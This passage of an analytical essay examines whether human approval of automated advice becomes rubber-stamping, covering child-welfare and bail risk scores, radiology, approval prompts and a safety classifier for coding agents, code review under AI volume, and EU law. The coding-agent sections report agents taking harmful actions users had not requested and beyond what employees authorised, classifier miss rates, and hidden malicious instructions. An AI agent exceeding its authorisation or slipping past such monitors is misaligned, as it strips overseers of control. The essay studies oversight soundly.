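The staff's resistance still counts against the prediction of rubber-stamping, because the score did not determine the outcome. But staff were judging families well rather than noticing that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the figures behind each score.

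Staff didn't ignore the tool either. After its launch, the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports that deserved a flag. They also didn't defer more as they got used to the tool, going along with 63% of flags in the first full year and 61% over the two years to November 2018.

### Why staff could disagree

Screeners had information the tool lacked. They had heard the caller's account, while the first version of the tool did not use the current allegation. They could also look up the family's records themselves, so when the tool wrongly counted zero earlier reports, they could still find the correct number. And they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

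Screeners also had time. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes, while a Polish interview took about five. In a survey, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when the score was high. Some had already searched the records before they saw the score, so this wasn't necessarily complacency. Others didn't search because the score already drew on the same data, which is a worse reason if the tool has misread the data.

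Finally, screeners had reasons to doubt the tool. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, another 11% saw them frequently, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk.

Staff were sometimes wrong to reject the tool's flags. The county found that they often rejected flags for older children whose reports did not feel like abuse or neglect, yet hospital data showed that these children had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county regarded the low agreement with flags as a problem and was considering stronger measures. But *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the staff did.

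In late 2017, calls increased while the hotline was short of staff. Screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool, although the argument about overload suggests they would have relied on the score. Some of the reports in the last group got high scores when staff finally ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later.

This was possible because getting a score took work. A screener had to enter the details of the report first, so it was easiest to act on her own quick impression. In the benefit office, the proposal is already on the screen and approval takes one click. Overload probably pushes people towards whatever takes the least effort, and only sometimes is that accepting the computer's answer.

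### Judges who went their own way

Kentucky gave its judges a similar default. From June 2011, they had to consider risk scores when setting bail, according to the slides for Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk became a bond that required no money, and judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial benefit of Kentucky's reform had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges face no oversight or penalties if they ignore the scores. The scores' influence on judges therefore seems to have faded with time, the reverse of what the early writers expected. However, the article gives no override rate, and the benefit could have shrunk for other reasons.

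In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) complained that there was virtually no evidence on how courts' use of risk scores affects incarceration or crime. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the scores.

Fear of blame may even encourage overriding here. If a judge releases a defendant who scored low and he commits a serious crime, the public may blame her. If she demands bail from someone who would have behaved well, she will probably never find out. She then has the opposite incentive to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's official, and may override a recommendation she thinks is probably right.

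Overriding can also reflect prejudice. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated a moderate score as a sign of low risk for white defendants but of higher risk for Black defendants. This resembles what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call selective adherence, in which public officials follow advice when it fits what they already believe. A judge who does this makes the decision herself but doesn't usefully check the score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American courts and likewise found that they used scores strategically, to manage competing pressures.

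### Newer evidence from child protection

People who see the same score can reach their decisions in very different ways, which outcome statistics don't show. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, therefore studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. A random draw determined which teams could see a risk score, and those teams looked at it only after forming an initial view.

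Staff changed their decision because of a high score only twice. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying the tool weighted a family's past too heavily. They never questioned a score that matched their judgment. They had time to think, spending an average of 12 minutes on each report, but they used the score mostly as confirmation.

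Asking the pathologists to decide before they saw the computer's answer protected them from wrong advice. The transcripts suggest that this practice can also leave people almost unaffected by the computer's advice, right or wrong, although the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them and the tool was new.

Randomised trials limit this finding. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with a sample of 4,681 and found that giving workers an algorithmic tool reduced hospital admissions for child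 injuries by 29%. They also found that, in team discussions, workers with the tool talked more about matters that complemented the tool's data.

People in the same line of work can therefore respond to a score without obeying it. But the trials didn't include a fault like Allegheny's, so they don't show how often workers would have followed a wrong score.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

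People can also rely too little on a computer's advice when the advice is good. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied the information that professional radiologists received. Information about the patient's context improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not improve it on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

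In an invented example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If this result is independent of her own evidence, she should multiply her odds by nine to get 9 to 4, or 69%. If she multiplies them by only three, she gets 43% and may send the patient home.

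The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both are based on the same shadow on the scan, the prediction adds less than it seems to, and multiplying by nine would be too much. So a person can trust an AI too little in general and still give its prediction too much weight when it agrees with them.

This result is hard to reconcile with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, unless people's response to AI advice depends on the task and how the AI presents the advice. It also offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on human approval. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

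### Were the conditions of the prediction absent?

A defender of the prediction can reply that it concerned advisers that, unlike these systems, produce many answers quickly and seem reliable. Allegheny's screeners had up to an hour for a report, had evidence of their own and could see that the tool was fallible. At launch, given one child whom a judge would later remove from home and one who would stay, the tool scored the first child higher only about 70% of the time. In Douglas County, even children with the highest score had only a 35% chance of removal within two years.

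De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a related explanation. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a computer after seeing it make mistakes. Forecasts of behaviour are bound to be wrong fairly often, so users have plenty of reason to doubt them. The doctors in SUPPORT, who did not change their care when they received computed prognoses, fit this pattern too.

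The reply is mostly right about Allegheny, but it limits the prediction of rubber-stamping. If people defer only when a system seems reliable and they lack time and evidence, human approval can work wherever an organisation supplies the time and evidence. The reply also doesn't fully explain when people defer, because neither visible errors nor a heavy workload determines this alone. Polish counsellors distrusted their software but let its results stand, while Allegheny's screeners were overloaded in late 2017 and still didn't defer.

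A defender who can always point to a missing condition also risks making the prediction impossible to refute. If a clerk has 420 files and time to check 42, she cannot check them all, and no observation could show otherwise. But she may still have control if she can choose the right 42, and that can be tested. If she chose at random, she would catch at most 10% of the errors on average. If she caught half of them by recognising suspicious files, that would count against the prediction under overload.

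The other claim is that people stop checking a system with a good record even when they have time. To test this, an office could give 30 clerks 42 files a day each, with a program that is wrong 0.5% of the time. It could plant ten errors among each clerk's files in the first three months, and again 18 months later. Errors would still make up less than 1% of the files, so the test would do little to keep clerks alert. With 300 planted errors in each period, the office would have roughly a four in five chance of noticing if the share clerks caught fell from 80% to 70%.

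If the rate stayed the same, and the clerks caught about as many errors as colleagues who decided the same files without seeing the program's proposals, the prediction would have failed in that office, and its defenders could not object that the conditions were too easy. A high override rate alone would not show this, because Kentucky's judges show that people can reject a computer's advice for bad reasons.

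## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent resembles the adviser that early writers on AI risk imagined much more closely than a child-protection score does. It produces many outputs, faster than a person can read them, and is right often enough for people to rely on it. Until August 2026, one widely used agent also asked by default for approval before most actions, and its maker has published figures on how people responded.

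### What the agent asks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The model only produces text. The software around it turns that text into actions, returns the results, and can make an action wait for approval.

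Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, finds that one fails and edits the file again. It may take dozens of steps like these before it reports back.

According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's manual for the coding agent Claude Code, the agent in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer can approve the action once or write a rule that approves a whole class of actions. She can also let the agent edit her project's files freely and look at the changes afterwards. Other options are to turn off nearly all the prompts, or to ask for a written plan that the agent may not start to carry out until she approves it.

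In manual mode, the user is in the loop. With approval prompts off, she is on the loop if she watches the screen and out of the loop if she doesn't.

### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published both figures to explain why it was offering a replacement for the prompts.

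A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. Users refuse about 30 of every thousand prompts, and at most one of those refusals is for the dangerous command. If users went from always refusing that command to always approving it, the approval rate would rise only from 97% to 97.1%.

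The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't simply approve whatever it proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, and rejecting it usually leads to a better one. Many of these rejections probably reflect design preferences rather than concern about danger. Still, people evidently read plans, which is a reason to ask them for a few large decisions rather than hundreds of small ones.

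The 97% also leaves out everyone who no longer answers prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a permission mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products that measured how often hidden malicious instructions succeeded. It didn't measure how often users approved prompts, so it doesn't show whether Codex users behave the same way.

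### A planted command

Anthropic's best evidence comes from a study that planted errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Anthropic also gave these commands to its classifier, a second AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run.

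The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. The missed commands were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so the two checks were not independent.

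Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Early writers had predicted this kind of decline, though over a much longer period, and Skitka's totals for the flight simulator could not show one. But the testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands near the start, so most of the failure came before they had much time to tire or build up trust.

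These results have limitations. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if the database had been destroyed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had no group whose only job was to judge whether the commands were dangerous, so we can't tell how many testers failed to read the command and how many read it but missed the danger.

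Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier screened actions. This comparison is much weaker than the one with the testers, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in each.

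### Why Anthropic handed the prompts to a classifier

In the resulting arrangement, called auto mode, the classifier lets most actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions.

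Anthropic's stated reasons for auto mode are that people were approving prompts out of habit and that many were turning the prompts off, which left no check at all. There is also a commercial reason. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of work, and an agent that doesn't wait for anyone can run for hours.

In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers' 13.6% suggests that careful reviewers are rare, at least among people with nothing at stake, but it doesn't measure how well a careful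 reviewer would do.

### Code review when the volume doubles

Programmers have a later chance to catch mistakes. They usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, which a colleague can read, comment on, and approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at one mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

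In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review on average.

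| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Careful work increased even though its share of the total fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were later about 310, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, close to what one would expect from 50% more reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People had a fairly fixed amount of attention, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of the overloaded superior, and most of the extra pull requests got no written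 comment.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than their colleagues' code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments, took about 20% longer from first review to merging, and were no less likely to get a human review. Scrutiny became thinner because there was more to review, and warnings about automation bias would not solve that problem.

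Some of the change was also company policy. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, without a human reviewer.

### What flat rates can show

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a drop from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change (the revert rate) also stayed flat. A manager could easily conclude that less review had done no harm.

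The merge rate says very little about that. It counts what got through the gate, and a gate that nobody guards lets everything through. The revert rate is more informative, because developers usually reverse a change after something has gone wrong. But somebody has to notice the fault first. If a share *p* of changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch a share *d* of those, and people later notice and reverse a share *v* of the rest, the revert rate is roughly

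*p*(1 − *d*)*v*.

With invented figures of 5% for *p*, 60% for *d* and 50% for *v*, 1% of changes are reverted and another 1% keep a fault that nobody has found. Now suppose reviewers catch only 40% of faults, and only a third of the faults they miss are noticed later, because fewer people know the code. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered fault doubles to 2%. If developers also make twice as many changes, the number of undiscovered faults quadruples.

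The flat rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a lot of broken code would have been hard to miss. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught many serious faults. To find out, the company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of changes that colleagues approved without comment.

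### Other projects

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. Longer changes could explain part of that fall, because they lower the figure even if reviewers write as much as before.

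*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, contrary to the early prediction, the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. Among projects that did skip reviews, the unreviewed share ranged from 69% for tests to 25% for bug fixes, so they seem to have been saving their attention for riskier work. However, a recorded review may be only a click, and agents' pull requests went through faster than people's in every month of the study.

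Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness, though. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were also merged faster on average, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were merged fastest and drew fewer comments than the other agents' did, perhaps because people gave it simpler tasks.

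*On Autopilot?* (2026), the least reassuring of these studies, found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect newcomers' work to need more checking.

The studies don't show a general decline into rubber-stamping. Some projects started with almost no review of agents' work and added it later. The clearest decline in review was at a company where management set a target for output but not for review.

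### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get her own work done and supervise the software that does it. Prompts interrupt her work, so she learns to clear them quickly. She also writes less code herself, so her skills fade, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

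In research on coding agents, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The same research describes developers as mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. A separate study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model.

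Much of this evidence comes from related subjects such as essays, chatbots and older kinds of automation, and some is developers' accounts of their own boredom. The paper reports no experiment that followed people who oversee agents and measured whether they got worse. Anthropic's planted commands partly fill the gap, but a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is far too quick to be a loss of skill. It looks like fatigue or habit, and a tired reviewer may recover overnight, unlike one who has forgotten how the payment system works.

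Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training could reward the system for producing more of it, which would make careful review even harder. If this hypothesis is right, approvals would do more harm than good as a safeguard.

The remedies they propose address different parts of the problem:

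- To reduce fatigue, the agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, and ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement. Employers could also schedule breaks and rotate the job.
- To make people think, the interface could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them what an approval assumes.
- To preserve skill, developers could regularly do some of the work without AI.
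- To detect decline, employers could plant errors and track whether reviews get shorter while the work gets more complicated.
- To improve motives, someone other than the person who benefits from the output could approve it.

The last of these is most at odds with how people use coding agents, since the user approves the agent's actions because she wants the result. The paper acknowledges that people may dislike systems that slow them down, and that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Its suggestions draw on earlier research, but nobody has shown that together they keep overseers of agents alert for months.

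Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. That difference is real, but people could still find a better way to supervise agents than reading every prompt.

### Watching instead of approving

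They may already be doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

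Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for weapons, users move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as they gain experience. This could well be better oversight, because a programmer who watches a whole task may see that the agent has misunderstood it, which she would probably miss if she reviewed one command at a time. Software also suits this approach because people can test the results and undo most edits.

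The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less emphasis on the increase in the same data, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise from 5% to 9% of turns is nearly a doubling, but it is only four more turns in a hundred.

Interruption rates alone don't show whether experienced users step in more often overall, because beginners can also refuse prompts. If a beginner sees two prompts per turn (an invented number) and refuses 3% of them (a later average for all users), she refuses something in about 6% of turns. With the 5% of turns that she interrupts, she may step in more often than an experienced user who interrupts 9%.

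Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is a kind of oversight. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

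Watching has two further weaknesses. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so an interruption can easily come too late to stop an irreversible action. The longest turns are hard to supervise because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. Anthropic's August post mentions that agents at Nuro, a robotics company, work overnight and hand over finished pull requests by morning. Nobody is watching overnight, so the protection comes from the classifier and from whoever reviews the pull request. He and colleagues found that human review was getting thinner at the company they studied.

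Agents can also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. But according to the current Claude Code manual, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, which probably gives up some of that protection for speed.

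A fair test would give two groups of programmers the same tasks. One group would be asked to approve every step, while the other would watch and interrupt. The researchers would plant harmful actions in both groups' sessions and would have to count only those that people stopped in time.

### Autonomy by setting

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected an AI adviser to gain authority that nobody had granted it. Coding agents get much of their autonomy more openly, when a programmer turns off the approval prompts or an administrator chooses a mode for the whole firm. This looks more like Sotala's second route, in which people release the AI, than his third, in which it stays confined and they approve whatever it recommends.

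The prediction was still partly right. Anthropic cites habitual approval as a reason for giving the decision to a classifier, so approval had become a formality before agents were officially granted autonomy. The early writers seem to have underestimated how annoying an empty formality is. Unlike a benefit clerk, who cannot remove her "approve" button, a programmer can remove hers in seconds, and a vendor can remove it for everyone.

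The vendor also plays a part in this by choosing the default mode. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, and Anthropic's manual now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In October the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps. People see a notice and can switch back, but if they never change the settings, Anthropic has granted the agent autonomy on their behalf.

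Openly letting a coding agent act without approval has an advantage over rubber-stamping its requests, because the people responsible can see that no human is checking its actions. The log shows that the prompts were off, and an employer can count such sessions, forbid them for some systems or limit what the agent can reach. When a tired programmer approves a command that deletes customer records, the log shows instead that a person authorised it, and she is likely to be blamed. Turning off the prompts does not in itself make the agent's actions any safer.

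## European law: requiring approval to be more than a formality

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data protection law, restricts important decisions about people that are made without human involvement. A European benefit office therefore can't remove the clerk who approves its program's proposals as easily as a programmer can turn off her coding agent's approval prompts. But the office could keep the clerk only to satisfy the rule, so regulators and courts have had to work out what she must do for her approval to count.

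### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

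The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since having somebody press a button could be enough to avoid the rule. Data protection authorities tried to close it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) quotes their joint European guidance, which requires the oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator also wrote that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to override the system, and must weigh its recommendation alongside all other available information. A clerk who approves 378 benefit proposals a day without opening the files would fail that test, and the law would treat her decisions as made by the program alone.

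According to Green, some of the guidance also warns that a process may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test, because a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, and it could do harm if an office turned it into a target. Suppose a program gets 1% of its proposals wrong, and the office tells its clerks to override 5% so that their work looks meaningful. Out of 1,000 proposals they must override 50, but only ten are wrong, so at least 40 of the overrides will replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

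### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The CJEU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

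Any maker of an advisory system can offer this defence. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could nonetheless itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU checked three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, and the court held that this term is broad enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, it had to affect the person significantly. On this point, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself a decision because the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

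The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it calculated the score that led the bank to refuse her a loan, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know.

The judgment comes close to defining de facto autonomy in law. The test is now whether the person who signs draws so strongly on the computed value that it determines the outcome. A decision that meets this test may still be legal under one of the three exceptions, but a loan officer's signature doesn't exempt the organisation from the test.

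It is less clear how to measure "draws strongly". According to a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), the CJEU took the German court's description of lending practice as given. A high refusal rate after low scores does not by itself show that lenders draw strongly on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 97 of them without seeing the score, the score hardly mattered. If they would have refused only 60, it changed the outcome for at least 38 people. As in the Polish job centres, the evidence needed to tell these cases apart is usually missing.

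On the CJEU's reasoning, SCHUFA's legal position depends on how banks it doesn't run use its scores. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses anyone below a cut-off, but only as information at a bank that investigates every applicant. The case also involved two companies, and the argument about the gap in protection is weaker when one office both runs the program and employs the clerk, because that office can be made to explain both. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nevertheless read the judgment as a general test. In their view, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, as long as the final decision rests decisively on the computed one.

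### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 specifies when a human has to take part, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to make that person's oversight effective. The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, credit scoring, public services and asylum. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems would fall into this class.

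The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

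| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a benefit clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | She knows that the program misreads one format of payslip |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may follow a proposal without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a recorded income from an estimated one |
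| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Her "refuse" button works |
| Interrupt the system safely | She can stop all proposals after a faulty update |

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues' four conditions require, but the list doesn't include having enough time to use them. A clerk with 40 seconds per file could have all five abilities and still be unable to check it properly. The deployer has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A court could plausibly decide that support includes enough time, but the wording leaves that open.

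A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The separation matters because adding a second crew member in Skitka's flight simulator did not significantly reduce errors. But the rule doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first concluded, and both start from a match that the system has proposed. EU or national law can also drop the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a wrong match can do great harm in those areas.

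### What "remain aware" can and cannot require

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The easiest way for a provider to comply would be to put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They see a real danger that providers will do only that, and argue that it should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement.

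Their reading is sensible, but providers can't achieve everything it requires on their own. The provider of the benefit program controls the screen and the instructions, so it can, for example, show the payslip beside the proposal or make approving as much work as refusing. The benefit office, as the deployer, controls each clerk's caseload and training, and what happens to her when she refuses a proposal. Article 14's clause on automation bias applies only to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to supply competent and supported overseers should also cover awareness of the bias, though they present this as a plausible interpretation rather than settled law.

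Proving a breach would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a clerk who knows all about automation bias may still approve a wrong refusal. One wrong approval doesn't show bias either, because the clerk might have made the same mistake without the program. Establishing a pattern takes many decisions, and somebody has to know which of them were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts will have to rely mainly on psychologists, who could review the working conditions, the warnings overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A record of many three-second approvals would probably be more persuasive than any test of a clerk's awareness.

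Sometimes there is no agreed right output. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The provider counts a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which indicates unfairness, but the overseer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair, because with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If she lets the selection stand, a court can't tell from the result whether she used her own judgment or deferred to the software.

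Reviewers can also give AI output too little weight, as the radiologists did with good predictions, but the Act doesn't mention this problem. A provider anxious to comply might design a system that encourages people to reject its output, and some of those rejections would hurt the people the decisions are about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have knowingly accepted this risk to keep people in charge.

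A provider can exempt a system in a listed area from these duties by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. But the provider's intention is poor evidence of how people will use the system. A tired clerk may well change her assessment to match the computer's, and no authority has to check the provider's claim before the product goes on sale.

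Finally, an office could comply with the AI Act, train its clerks, warn them about automation bias and give them a working override, and the clerks might still approve practically everything the program proposes. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that after SCHUFA those decisions could still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### When the duties start

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the clause on automation bias. As of October 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14, and no court has had to decide what "remain aware" means.

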